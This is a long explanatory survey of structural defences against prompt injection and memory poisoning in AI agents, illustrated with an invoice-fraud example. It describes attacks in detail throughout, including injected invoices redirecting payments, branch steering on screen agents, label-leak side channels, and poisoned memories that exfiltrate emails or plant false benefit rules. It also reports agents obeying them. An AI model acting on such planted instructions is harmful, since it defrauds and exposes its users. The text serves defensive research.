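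Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo with the old model GPT-4o as both the agent and the rule writer. With one attempt per case, the benchmark's fixed attacks succeeded 39.9% of the time without a defence and 1.0% with Progent, while the agent completed ordinary tasks about as often. A simpler defence, which removed unneeded tools before the task began, let more attacks through and blocked more legitimate work. It can only keep or remove a whole tool, so it can't block a tool's misuse while allowing its legitimate uses.

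The 1.0% figure is weak evidence for the solver's value, because the researchers set Progent to approve every expansion automatically to simulate a careless user. With that setting, the protection came from how well GPT-4o wrote the rules. The rules it wrote from the user's request alone were enough to reduce attack success to 2.5%.

Rejecting every expansion gave the lowest rate of any automatic setting. Human review reduced it to zero, though Shi and colleagues assumed a security-conscious reviewer who would refuse to add a malicious payee. Only 6% of rule changes were expansions, so a reviewer would have few to consider.

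On a second benchmark, ASB, attack success fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the attacks that still succeeded involved malicious tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones. Handwritten rules blocked these attacks too.

The evaluation of Progent left out two AgentDojo attacks that steer the agent towards a different but legitimate hotel. Booking a hotel is part of the task in those cases, and Progent isn't designed to stop attacks that need only the permissions the task requires.

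### An independent test

In June 2026, Narisetty and colleagues repeated the AgentDojo test with a much weaker model, Qwen2.5-7B, as both agent and rule writer. They work at LaunchSafe, which builds agent-security tools on the same principle. They took the first eight user tasks in each of three areas, paired each task with every attack in its area, and ran the set three times. They used AgentDojo's standard attack and an adaptive one designed to get the rule writer to permit the harmful action.

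| Area | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, Progent | Adaptive attack success, Progent | Task success under attack, no defence | Task success under attack, Progent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% | 31.9% | 31.9% |
| Slack (workplace chat) | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% | 47.5% | 20.8% |
| Workspace (email, calendar, files) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 56.3% | 28.5% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% | 45.2% | 27.1% |

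Progent cut the average attack success rate to about a sixth of what it was without the defence, and the adaptive attack did no better than the standard one. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that the adaptive attack's milder wording made the agent less likely to obey, so that attack's 2.6% success rate may be due as much to a weak attack as to a strong defence.

In banking, the area closest to the invoice assistant, however, the adaptive attack succeeded more often than the standard one. The rise of 1.8 percentage points is larger than the standard deviation of either figure (0.7 and 1.3), although the researchers dismiss it as within one standard deviation. Three runs are too few to tell whether the rise is real.

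With Progent, task success under attack fell from 45.2% to 27.1%, and each task needed about 15 times as many model calls, mainly to write and update the rules. In Workspace, the agent completed about half as many tasks with no security benefit, because no attack there had succeeded even without Progent. Shi and colleagues saw no comparable loss with GPT-4o, so the smaller model may have written worse rules.

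Narisetty and colleagues tested one small model with one adaptive attack template, which can't show how Progent would fare against a determined attacker. They didn't try attacks optimised automatically using the model's internal workings, or attacks that use only permitted actions. Shi and colleagues had run three adaptive attacks, one of them automated, and these also raised the attack success rate only slightly.

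More broadly, Narisetty and colleagues complain that researchers test structural defences mostly on fixed attacks. The 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues broke had also looked strong on fixed tests. The comparison is imperfect, because rewording an injection may get it past a classifier but won't add an account to an allowlist. The attacker would have to influence whoever or whatever writes the list, or find a harmful action that the rules already permit. But Narisetty and colleagues found no standard, independent test of a range of structural defences against attackers who adapt. Until one exists, low attack success rates mainly show how these defences handle known attacks.

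### Limits built into payments

Progent's rules work only on tool calls with named fields. An agent that shops by clicking on a web page may output only screen positions, which give a rule no payee or amount to check. The payment system still receives the payee and amount, so it can apply a limit however the agent places the order.

OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) announced a payment service for agents in November, built with American Express, Mastercard and Visa. It is available first to ChatGPT Pro subscribers in the US, through OpenAI's personal agents, called dots. The user saves a card in the wallet but must approve every purchase the agent proposes. The wallet shows the proposed purchase, the full cost and the card to be charged, and the user confirms with a face scan, a fingerprint or a similar check. The card network then issues a token, a substitute card number with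 its own security code and expiry date, and charges the real card. Neither the agent nor the merchant receives the real card details, according to The Paypers' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Wallet for agent payments*.

Like Claude Code's GitHub proxy, the token keeps a secret out of the agent's reach. It doesn't prevent a bad purchase, so the user still has to notice that something is wrong before approving.

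Limits built into a token make it much less useful if stolen. VentureBeat reports that tokens under OpenAI's earlier Agentic Commerce Protocol worked only for specific merchants and amounts. Visa's arrangement with OpenAI, announced in June 2026, ties each card token to a specific agent, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI plugs Visa into ChatGPT so AI agents can shop and pay*.

Merchants' fraud detectors may still decline an agent's purchase after the user has approved it. Help Net Security's *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number* (2026) notes that retailers have tuned their defences to stop automated checkout and now have to distinguish wanted bots from unwanted ones.

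OpenAI eventually wants users to be able to approve purchases in advance, within set spending limits, product categories and time periods. The first release does not include these controls, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Wallet, allowing AI agents to shop and pay*. Fortune (2026) reports that Visa also expects people to approve most agent purchases individually at first. Axios' *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure* (2026) suggests that coding agents could later buy computing services on their own within limits set by the user.

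Approving purchases in advance would turn the wallet into a policy gate and change how much damage an agent could do. OpenAI's enterprise guide uses the term "maximum completed effect" for the worst outcome an agent can complete before another independent decision. If the user approves every purchase, the maximum effect is a single purchase that the user failed to check properly. If the user approves $500 of office supplies a week in advance, it is the whole $500, repeated each week until someone notices.

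Category and time limits are also planned. A category limit would stop the agent from buying jewellery, but not from buying paper from a fraudulent stationer. A time limit would end a permission that the user had forgotten.

### What a signed payment proves

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) uses a chain of digitally signed records, called mandates, to link what the user authorised to the final payment. The signatures reveal any later change to the details. VentureBeat reports that more than 60 partners, including Mastercard and PayPal, helped Google develop the protocol.

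A signature can't correct a choice that an injection influenced earlier. *Whispers of Wealth* (2026) tested an AP2 shopping agent based on Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older model. Injections in outside content manipulated the agent's product ranking in every case, and instructions given directly to the agent exposed data from other accounts in 20% of cases. None of the attacks had to break a signature. *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv et al., 2026) analysed the newer AP2 version 0.2 and likewise concluded that valid signatures alone don't ensure that a purchase reflects the user's intent.

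Related systems don't solve this problem either. According to *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (2026), Mastercard's Verifiable Intent proves what the user authorised, but only after the event, so it helps settle disputes rather than prevent losses. ZTRV, another proposal, adds single-use codes that tie a mandate to the circumstances in which the agent uses it. The check takes about 3.8 milliseconds, but ZTRV's developers say it doesn't address injections that change the meaning of a request.

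Version 0.2 of the AP2 specification also leaves limits on the payee unenforced, which is directly relevant to the invoice fraud. *Protocol-Level Attacks on Agentic Commerce Platforms* (2026) identifies this as one of 14 vulnerabilities in that version, and one of three that come from the specification itself rather than from Google's sample code. A developer who wants an AP2 agent to pay only confirmed suppliers therefore has to add that check separately, for example with a rule like the one in Progent that forbids unlisted accounts.

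## Controlling what untrusted data can influence

Progent's rule against unlisted accounts checks the account number in a payment, but not whether that number came from the user or from a stranger's email. Other structural defences track where data came from and let an agent read untrusted data while limiting what that data can influence. For example, an invoice might supply the amount of a payment but not add a payment or choose the recipient. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) explains that an action can be unsafe because of what influenced it, even if nothing in its content looks harmful.

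### Labels that travel with the data

Information-flow control attaches a provenance label to each piece of data and uses the labels to decide which actions to allow. The technique dates from the 1970s, and *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes how it applies to agents. Each label has an integrity part, which marks the data as trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality part, which lists who may read it.

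New data inherits the labels of everything that went into it. If *z* derives from *x* and *y*, then

label(*z*) = label(*x*) ⊔ label(*y*)

where ⊔, called the join, gives the stricter combination. Mixing trusted and untrusted data gives untrusted data. For confidentiality, only people who may read both sources may read the result. If the user and a supplier may read an invoice, and the user and an accountant may read a bank statement, then only the user may read a summary of the two.

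Before each tool call, ordinary software compares the labels with a policy. Kolluri and colleagues consider two rules sufficient for most practical cases. The trusted-action rule allows a consequential action, such as a payment, only if untrusted data did not influence the decision to take it. The rule can also require that particular arguments, such as the payee, be free of untrusted influence. The permitted-flow rule allows a message only if every recipient is authorised to read its contents.

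These rules are hard to apply to language models without blocking legitimate tasks. Software can't reliably determine which parts of the context shaped an output, so the safe course is to give the output the combined label of everything in the context. Once the assistant has read one invoice, every later decision counts as untrusted. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) measured the effect with GPT-4o in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*. An ordinary agent completed 98.8% of AgentDojo's harmless banking tasks without label checks and 37.5% with them.

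### A planner that never sees the invoice

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposes splitting the agent into two models to keep untrusted text out of the planner's context. A privileged model takes the user's request and can call tools, but never receives untrusted text. A quarantined model processes the untrusted text and has no tools. An ordinary program, the controller, passes data between them.

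In the invoice assistant, the privileged model would request an invoice, and the controller would fetch it, store the text as `$INVOICE`, and return only that name. The privileged model would then request the bill's details, and the controller would pass the text to the quarantined model and store the output as `$BILL`. When the privileged model requested a payment using `$BILL`, the controller would fill in the account and amount. The controller may show the privileged model an output from the quarantined model only if it can verify that the output is harmless, for example because it is one of a fixed set of categories.

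An injection in the invoice can't make the quarantined model call a tool, but it can change the account number in the model's answer. The money would then go to the attacker even though the planner's steps were correct. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026), a formal comparison of agent designs, finds the same weakness with private data. Without labels, an injection can make the quarantined model copy the user's notes into a reply that the agent then sends as planned.

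Willison called his own proposal "pretty bad". It makes an assistant harder to build and less pleasant to use, and a single programming mistake that lets untrusted text reach the privileged model would undo the protection.

### CaMeL: the plan as a program

CaMeL, short for "capabilities for machine learning", adds labels to the dual-model pattern. Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), a paper from Google DeepMind. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains how it works:

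1. The privileged model turns the user's request into a program in a restricted form of Python. It does this before the agent has read any untrusted data.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. When a line requires someone to make sense of untrusted text, the interpreter calls the quarantined model and asks for an answer in a set format, such as an email address.
3. The interpreter labels each value with its source and permitted readers, and records which values derive from which others.
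4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against a policy for that tool. It can then allow the call, refuse it or ask the user.

If the user asks the invoice assistant to pay this week's bills, the program and the policy might look like this, in simplified form:

```
# The plan, written before the assistant opens any invoice
for invoice in get_invoices("this week"):
    bill = ask_quarantined_model("Find the account and amount", invoice)
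    pay(account=bill.account, amount=bill.amount)

# The policy for pay, checked before every payment
allow if account came only from the user
allow if account is on the user's confirmed list
otherwise ask the user
```

The invoices come from outside, so the interpreter labels them untrusted, and `bill.account` inherits that label.

| What a malicious invoice attempts | Result |
|---|---|
| Forward the user's bank statements | Stopped, because the plan contains no call that sends email |
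| Send the money to an unlisted account | Held, because the number is untrusted and unlisted, so the user has to decide |
| Raise a listed supplier's bill from $640 to $1,900 | Not stopped, because the policy doesn't restrict the amount |
| Redirect the payment to a different listed supplier | Not stopped, because that account is also on the list |
| Charge for work that a listed supplier never did | Not stopped, because the loop pays every invoice it finds |

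A stricter policy could also require a trusted amount. But the amounts come from the invoices, so the interpreter would then prompt the user about every bill.

For payments alone, this policy does little more than an allowlist. Labels add more when the assistant handles private data. Suppose the plan also has the quarantined model write each supplier a payment notice from the invoice and the user's bank statement. An injection could make the model include the user's balance. An allowlist of recipients would allow the email, because the supplier is a permitted recipient. CaMeL would block it, because the notice inherits the bank statement's label and the supplier isn't permitted to read the statement. CaMeL would also block a harmless notice made from the same two documents, because the label depends only on the notice's sources.

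### What CaMeL guarantees

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) identifies control-flow integrity as the main part of CaMeL's guarantee. This means that a plan based only on the user's request and other trusted information fixes which tool calls can happen. Untrusted data may affect which of the plan's existing branches runs, but it can't add a new one. CaMeL also ensures that every call complies with the operator's policies. If the operator sets none, only control-flow integrity remains, and an invoice can still supply any account number.

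Neither part ensures that the values are true. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) makes this point about code-writing agents in general: if the plan sends an email based on calendar data, an injection in the calendar can still change what the email says.

The guarantee assumes that the user, the planning model and the tools are trustworthy, and that the labels and policies are correct. A malicious instruction that the user pastes into the request therefore counts as trusted. CaMeL would not have helped in Anthropic's internal exercise, where an employee ran a malicious prompt by hand.

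A planner can also remove this protection by writing a plan that lets untrusted data determine the agent's actions. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) tested CaMeL on a task in which the user asks the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. In two runs without policy checks, the planner wrote a program that could carry out whichever tool calls the file specified, and the attack succeeded even though the agent kept to its plan.

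### How CaMeL performed in tests

In its developers' tests on AgentDojo, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. It completed far fewer when the developers of three other systems later ran it. *SecureClaw* (2026) connected CaMeL's published code to AgentDojo through an adapter. Wen, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTSYS*, used GPT-4o mini, an old and fairly weak model. Garby and colleagues ran only the banking tasks, using GPT-5.2, which is newer but has also since been replaced.

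| Tester | Harmless tasks completed with CaMeL | Comparison | Successful attacks on CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| SecureClaw | 30% (29 of 97) | 61% with SecureClaw | 0 of 629 |
| Wen and colleagues | 30% | 64% with no defence | 0% |
| Garby and colleagues | 38% (18 of 48 runs) | 67% with CaMeL's policies off | 0 of 231 |

These were AgentDojo's standard attacks, with one attempt per run and no adaptation. The zeros fit CaMeL's design, since most of these attacks need a tool call that the plan doesn't contain. Garby and colleagues found that in 97 of the 144 combinations of banking task and attack, the legitimate plan would never include the calls the attacker needed. With policies off, one of 240 attacks succeeded against GPT-5.2 and four of 382 against MiMo-v2.5.

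The testers used different models, policies and software, so we can't tell from the table how useful CaMeL is. Garby and colleagues' comparison is the most informative because only the policies changed. CaMeL completed 38% of tasks with either model when the policies were on, compared with 67% and 71% when they were off. There were only 16 different tasks, so the margins of error are above 20 percentage points, but a similar fall with both models makes chance a less likely explanation. Much of the drop in task completion under CaMeL in this test came from the policies, which made some tasks impossible.

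CaMeL also uses more tokens than an undefended agent. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) measured 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens on the median AgentDojo task with GPT-4o. Wen and colleagues counted about 7.4 times as many tokens in total with GPT-4o mini. A total gives long tasks more weight than a median does, and the weaker model may have had to rewrite more faulty plans.

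### FIDES: hiding values as they arrive

CaMeL's planner writes its program before it has seen any results, whereas FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, plans one step at a time. After each tool call, FIDES compares the label of each field in the result with the label of the planner's context. It shows the planner any field that wouldn't make the context more restricted. It stores the others as variables and shows the planner only their names, so the context keeps its trusted label.

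The invoice assistant's planner might receive an email's arrival time, which the mail system records, and the variable name `#invoice_1.body#` in place of its text. It could have an isolated model extract the bill into a new variable, then pass that variable to the payment tool. The software fills in the values just before the call. The decision to pay is still trusted and the account number is still untrusted, so a policy can treat them differently.

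The planner can open a variable if it needs the contents, but the text then enters its context, the context becomes untrusted, and the policy blocks consequential calls from then on. A less restrictive option is to query the isolated model for a yes-or-no answer, such as whether an email requests a meeting. One bit is too little to hold a hidden instruction, so an operator may choose to let the planner act on it. The email still has some influence, because one bit can determine whether a payment happens.

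Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o and a standard attack that assumes the attacker knows which tools the agent has. The completion rates below are averages across the benchmark's four areas.

| Agent | Successful attacks | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no label checks | 152 | 84% |
| Ordinary agent, label checks | 0 | 42% |
| FIDES, no label checks | 21 | 61% |
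| FIDES, label checks | 0 | 50% |

The checks stopped every attack with or without FIDES. The hidden variables let the agent complete some tasks that the checks would otherwise have blocked. With o1, a stronger reasoning model from the same period, FIDES's lead over the ordinary agent with checks grew from 8 to 16 percentage points.

The zeros exclude three attacks that AgentDojo's automatic scoring counted as successful against FIDES. Costa and colleagues reviewed these and judged them harmless or wrongly scored. Their policies also didn't check whether a tool's arguments were trusted, so FIDES could pay a fraudster's account as long as the decision to make a payment came from the user.

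### AgentSys: isolating working memory

An ordinary agent keeps every tool result in its context, so an injection that fails at one step can still succeed at the next. Wen and colleagues measured this with undefended agents on tasks that took four tool calls. Attacks succeeded 61% of the time when they arrived in the first tool result, 15% in the second and 6% in the third.

AgentSys discards most of each tool result. When the main agent calls a tool, it specifies which fields it wants, such as a supplier's name, an account number and an amount. A temporary worker agent reads the raw result in a separate context and returns those fields. Ordinary software accepts the answer only if it is valid JSON, a standard format for structured data.

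A worker can call further tools if it needs more information. A validator, another language model, first checks any call that could have a side effect. It receives the user's request and the earlier calls but not the raw results. If the validator rejects the call, a third model removes anything in the result that looks like an instruction, and the worker tries again. AgentSys therefore combines a structural defence with detection. Wen and colleagues tested the parts separately on AgentDojo with GPT-4o mini.

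| Version | Harmless tasks completed | Attack success, one attempt |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 63.5% | 30.7% |
| Isolation only | 56.1% | 2.2% |
| Validator and cleaning only | 62.5% | 8.6% |
| Full AgentSys | 64.4% | 0.8% |

Isolation did the most to stop attacks, and the detection steps recovered the lost tasks. The full system used about four times as many tokens as the undefended agent. On ASB, the second benchmark used for Progent, 4.25% of attacks succeeded.

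AgentSys gives a weaker assurance than CaMeL or FIDES because the main agent reads the returned values. A text field can still contain an instruction, and the validator doesn't check the main agent's own calls. A fraudster's account number would also fit the requested format. An automated attacker that repeatedly revised its injections raised the overall attack success rate to 2.1%. In banking, the rate rose from 2.8% to 6.9%, or from four of 144 cases to ten.

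### Leaks that the labels miss

A side channel reveals information through a program's behaviour rather than through the data it sends. CaMeL's developers found side channels in their own system. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, describe three: how many times a loop runs, whether an error occurs and how long the program takes. If a plan made one web request for each unpaid bill, the website's owner could count the user's unpaid bills even though no request mentioned them. Tallam and Miller suggest that the system block consequential calls or ask the user when a loop's length depends on private data and the calls are inside that loop.

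Costa and colleagues deliberately accept some leaks of this kind. FIDES restricts direct flows of secret data, but an observer may still learn something from the order of the agent's tool calls. Preventing that too would block an agent that had read anything secret from making almost any further call that outsiders might observe.

Garby and colleagues found further gaps in CaMeL's tracking. CaMeL updates a variable's label when the program changes the variable. But a program can also leave a variable unchanged because of a secret, and then the variable's value reveals something about the secret while its label remains public. Nothing tracks labels when a plan fails and CaMeL asks for a new one, because the software that handles retries runs outside the interpreter. Each blocked attempt can reveal one bit of a secret, and repeated attempts can reveal the rest. Garby and colleagues also found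 that placing an untrusted value inside a longer piece of text could make it count as trusted.

The last of these is an ordinary bug that a programmer can fix, but tests on known attacks are unlikely to expose such gaps. Garby and colleagues therefore built LLMbda, a small programming language in which every operation passes on labels. They used the proof-checking language Lean to prove that secret or untrusted inputs can't affect public or trusted results, except for whether the program finishes. CaMeL has no such proof, and its developers call one a "crucial direction" for future work.

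Randori, an agent written in LLMbda, completed 75% of the banking tasks with GPT-5.2 and its checks always on, about twice as many as CaMeL with policies on. Attacks succeeded in two of 1,296 attacked runs across three models. Randori completes so many tasks partly because its planner can endorse data, which means declaring in advance that it will treat a particular untrusted value as trusted. Without endorsement, its completion rate with Qwen3.7-plus fell from 75% to 63%.

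Both successful attacks exploited an endorsement. The user had asked the agent to pay a bill by following the instructions in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. The proof does not cover these attacks, which work like the earlier invoice fraud, because the plan had declared the file trustworthy.

### Wrong labels and lost labels

All of these systems depend on someone labelling data correctly when it arrives. In practice, a programmer writes a wrapper for each tool that labels its results. Costa and colleagues inferred an email's permitted readers from its sender and recipients, though the sender may have shared it more widely. They note that a sender's address could be trusted if the mail server had authenticated it, even when the message itself could not be trusted.

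In the tests, a field was labelled untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack used it. The labels therefore covered every place a test attack could come from, but operators have no such list for their own systems. Suppose a company labels a shared folder trusted because it is internal, but suppliers can upload files to it. A malicious invoice in that folder would count as trusted, and so would every decision it influenced.

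One FIDES run shows how hard it can be to label even a single field. The user asked for a password change if any recent transaction looked suspicious. Transaction amounts and dates were labelled as trusted, and descriptions as untrusted. The agent judged one transaction suspicious from its size alone and changed the password, which the policy allowed. But anyone who sends the user money chooses the amount, so an outsider could influence a field labelled as trusted.

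Labelling everything untrusted would avoid such mistakes but block most useful work. Costa and colleagues mention that a system could relabel a document as trusted after a classifier finds no injection in it, but warn that this can weaken the guarantee. Any injection the classifier missed could then influence every later action that relied on the document.

Labels can also disappear when one agent passes work to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues connected three CaMeL agents running on GPT-5.2. A coordinating agent asked one agent for records from a database, had the quarantined model summarise them and asked another agent to send the summary to a colleague. The coordinator correctly treated the summary as untrusted but included it in its request to the sending agent. That agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, so an instruction hidden in the database changed its plan,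 and it emailed the records to an outsider as well.

The researchers' remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and untrusted values separately and keeps the labels attached. On a version of AgentDojo for groups of agents, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent separately and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. The researchers demonstrated the flaw with an attack built for the purpose. The benchmark's own attacks would barely have revealed it.

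### Plans that have to wait for the data

An agent can plan a task like "Pay this week's bills" in advance because it does the same thing for every invoice. It can't plan "Do whatever the landlord's letter asks" until it has read the letter, because it doesn't know which tools it will need. Costa and colleagues count 44% of AgentDojo's banking tasks and 43% of its Slack tasks as depending on the data in this way, compared with 10% of travel tasks and 5% of workspace tasks. An agent using CaMeL can't adapt its plan to the letter. An agent using FIDES can read the letter but then can't use consequential tools, though Kolluri and colleagues' version allows it to if the user endorses the text.

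Advance planning can also work for agents that operate a computer through its screen, even though they normally look at the screen before every click. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) found in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* that many of these tasks are more predictable than they appear. In their system, CaMeL-NOVA, the planner writes a branch for each situation it can anticipate, such as a login page or a cookie notice. A quarantined model describes the screen, another isolated call answers yes-or-no questions about the description, and the interpreter picks the matching branch. The plans average 41 tool calls and 213 lines of code, compared with about five calls and 52 lines for CaMeL on AgentDojo.

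Foerster and colleagues report that the system retains up to 57% of the performance of frontier models, a figure that allows five attempts per task. The undefended agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, completed 109 automatically scored tasks on the OSWorld benchmark. With CaMeL-NOVA, it completed 62 of them within five attempts and 31 on a single attempt. A small open model scored 24.4% undefended and 29.0% protected, but the protected agent had three attempts. With one attempt, it would have scored about 22%.

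CaMeL-NOVA used 1.88 times as many tokens as the undefended agent. A version based on FIDES used 29.6 times as many, because it sends the full history to the planner at every step.

The fixed plan prevents an injection from adding new actions, but an attacker can still deceive the model that reads the screen. For example, a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement can send the agent down the plan's branch for dismissing cookie notices and on to a malicious website. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. They tested two defences, comparing the screenshot with the page's underlying code and having a second model check the first, and their attacks got past both. Policies on labels, like Progent's rules, are hard to apply here because a click gives them only a screen position to check.

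*Twin Agent* (2026) allows more flexibility by dividing the work between two agents. One explores the untrusted material and sends short hints to the other, which acts and can adjust its plan without reading the material itself. Operators can limit the length of the hints, which improves security but reduces the number of tasks completed. The system greatly reduced attack success on three benchmarks, but it has no formal guarantee, and a short hint may still contain an account number.

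## Persistent memory

A provenance label protects a payment only while software keeps track of the label. If the invoice assistant saves an account number from an untrusted invoice and the label is lost, in next month's session the assistant may treat that number as something the user said. Memory poisoning means planting a false or malicious entry in the information an agent keeps between sessions.

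### How an agent remembers

A language model retains nothing between sessions, so other software has to store information and add it to the context later. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a cycle. Before each session, the memory system searches its store for entries related to the user's request and places them in the context. After the agent has worked on the task, the system turns the record of the session, including tool results, into new entries and may merge or rewrite old ones.

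An entry in persistent memory might be a saved preference, such as "pay invoices on Fridays", or a note containing a supplier's bank details. A coding agent may load a project instruction file with standing directions for everyone who works on the code. A scheduled task stores a request and its progress, such as which bills the agent has already paid, and can run when the user isn't there.

Memory entries can be saved without the user asking. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes four ways that entries arise. The agent may save something explicitly, or because its system prompt requires it. Software may summarise a long history to save space (compaction). The agent may also turn past experience into a procedure for later tasks.

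### Why a stored entry differs from a message

Suppose an invoice in March contains a line claiming that the user prefers to pay the paper supplier at a new account, which belongs to a fraudster. The user has already paid that bill and only wants a summary, so no money moves, but the assistant saves the line as a preference. In April the supplier sends a genuine invoice. The assistant loads the preference and pays the fraudster, although April's invoice and the user's request are both harmless.

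A poisoned memory entry also returns in a position the model trusts. *Trojan Hippo Bench* (Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2026) points out that software often puts memories in the system prompt, so they bypass defences designed for tool results. In the *AgentCanary* (2026) tests, poisoned memory worked against most models, and many agents appeared to trust retrieved memories without rechecking them.

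Yang and colleagues measured how much of the harm comes later. They added one malicious text to a tool result in the first session, then had GPT-5.6 Luna continue with ordinary tasks. They tested each of five memory systems on 93 sequences of tasks. Another model had tuned the text for each system to maximise its later effect.

| Memory system | Agent obeyed in the first session | Agent obeyed in later sessions, on average | Sequences with at least one later success |
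|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 19% | 44% | 71% |
| Graphiti | 4% | 9% | 30% |
| Letta | 26% | 46% | 51% |
| Mem0 | 10% | 21% | 40% |
| Memora | 25% | 30% | 67% |

With every system, the agent obeyed more often in later sessions than in the first. A test that ended after the first session would have missed most of the danger. This pattern depended on tuning, since untuned texts had more effect in the first session than later. The attacks were weaker when the memory already held about 48 ordinary conversations. In that test, which mixed several kinds of task, the share of sequences in which an attack succeeded in a later session ranged from zero with Letta to 45% with Memora.

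Deleting the original entry may not remove all of the malicious text. In all five systems, Yang and colleagues found copies of it in entries from later sessions.

### Where a check could catch the false payee

The false payee passes three points where a check could stop it.

| Point | What a detector has to work with | What a structural limit could do |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the note in March | A plain statement about bank details | Refuse the note because the session read an outside invoice |
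| Loading the note in April | The note and the new request, but usually not the March invoice | Keep the note away from payment decisions, if it still has its source label |
| Paying the bill in April | An account number and an amount, perhaps with the note that supplied them | Refuse any account that isn't on the confirmed list |

The month between writing and payment gives a reviewer far more time than most reversal windows do, but only if something prompts a search.

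Scanning a note when it is saved to memory has little to find if the note is false but contains no instruction. Karunanidhi (2026), in *Utility Under Attack*, tested this on Aegis, a memory product from Karunanidhi's own company. The test added 360 false statements, such as a wrong count of the user's Spotify playlists, to a benchmark of long chat histories. These made up 1.2% of the stored entries, yet accuracy on 120 questions fell from 85% to 30%. Aegis's screening rejected none of the false statements, although it had caught 83% of hidden instructions in a separate test.

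The attacker in this test knew the questions and worded the statements to match them, which someone without that knowledge might not be able to do. But a better scanner would have the same difficulty, because it would need access to the real account number to recognise the false one.

### Trojan Hippo Bench

Das and colleagues studied a different harm, the theft of private information through an email assistant. The attacker sends one email, and the assistant saves its hidden instructions while reading the inbox. When the user mentions finance, health, legal matters, tax or identity documents in a later session, the assistant emails the user's message to the attacker. An attack counted as successful only if that email contained all the personal information in the message.

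The researchers compared four kinds of memory. The first is an explicit list that the agent updates when asked to remember something. The second, Mem0, uses a model to extract facts from each exchange. The third splits past conversations into searchable pieces, and the fourth keeps the most recent text in the context. An automated attacker refined its email for up to 40 rounds against each combination of topic, memory and defence, and the researchers then tested the best version on new cases.

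They also tested four defences. The first saves only the user's own messages, and the second saves nothing from a session in which the agent read email. The third cuts each entry to 80 characters, to separate a trigger from its instruction. The fourth labels everything the agent saves after reading email as untrusted, and blocks sending in any session where the agent reads email or loads a labelled entry.

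The table gives results after 100 harmless sessions for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which Google has since replaced. Each cell shows the attack success rate, then the average success rate on seven kinds of ordinary task.

| Defence | Explicit list | Extracted facts (Mem0) | Searchable pieces | Recent text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85% / 74% | 80% / 94% | 85% / 99% | 100% / 86% |
| Save only the user's messages | Not tested | 10% / 76% | 5% / 89% | 5% / 75% |
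| Save nothing after reading email | 0% / 54% | 5% / 66% | 5% / 71% | 0% / 57% |
| Limit entries to 80 characters | 85% / 59% | 20% / 79% | 30% / 89% | Not tested |
| Label entries and block sending | 0% / 51% | 0% / 65% | 0% / 71% | 0% / 57% |

Attacks on GPT-5-mini, another older model, succeeded 15% to 85% of the time without defences. Every defence reduced this to zero except the length limit, under which 15% of attacks still succeeded when memory was stored as searchable pieces.

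The small differences between defences mean little. Das and colleagues describe 60 runs per figure, but every rate is a multiple of 5%, as if there were only 20 separate results. A true success rate as high as 14% could plausibly produce no successes in 20 attempts. Gemini also leaked data 5% of the time with no memory, so the few remaining successes may not have come through memory.

The averages for ordinary tasks hide complete failure on some kinds of task. When the agent saved nothing after reading email, it failed every task that depended on recalling one of those sessions. Under the labelling policy, it failed all tasks of both kinds that required reading email and then sending a reply without drawing on earlier sessions. Saving only the user's messages mostly affected the agent's recall of its own suggestions, which fell from 95% to 25% when memory was stored as searchable pieces.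 Even so, these agents were much more useful than one with no memory, which averaged 18%.

Either restriction on saving would keep the false payee out of the invoice assistant's memory, but the length limit would not, since a supplier's name and account number fit into 80 characters. The labelling policy would stop the fraudulent payment if it treated payments like emails, but it would then also stop the assistant from paying any invoice it had just read. Das and colleagues prove that the policy blocks the two-session attack provided that the labels survive, so the proof doesn't cover an agent that puts untrusted content into an unlabelled entry.

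### A false rule in a benefits office

A poisoned entry can also change decisions without triggering any unusual action. In *The Containment Gap* (Hossain, Hossain and colleagues, 2026), a simulated agent approves or denies welfare claims. The correct rule is to approve households of more than two people with an income below $40,000. At the 11th of 40 claims, the researchers inserted a false policy note into the agent's memory, with an instruction to deny applicants from Region B with incomes below $30,000.

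With Qwen2.5-3B, a small model, average accuracy over three runs fell from 91% to 56%, and the agent wrongly denied 89% of eligible Region B applicants. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o also followed the note in every targeted case, but their overall accuracy fell less, from 100% to 87.5%. Each model made five wrong decisions out of 40 in a single run, so the 100% attack rate is based on very few cases.

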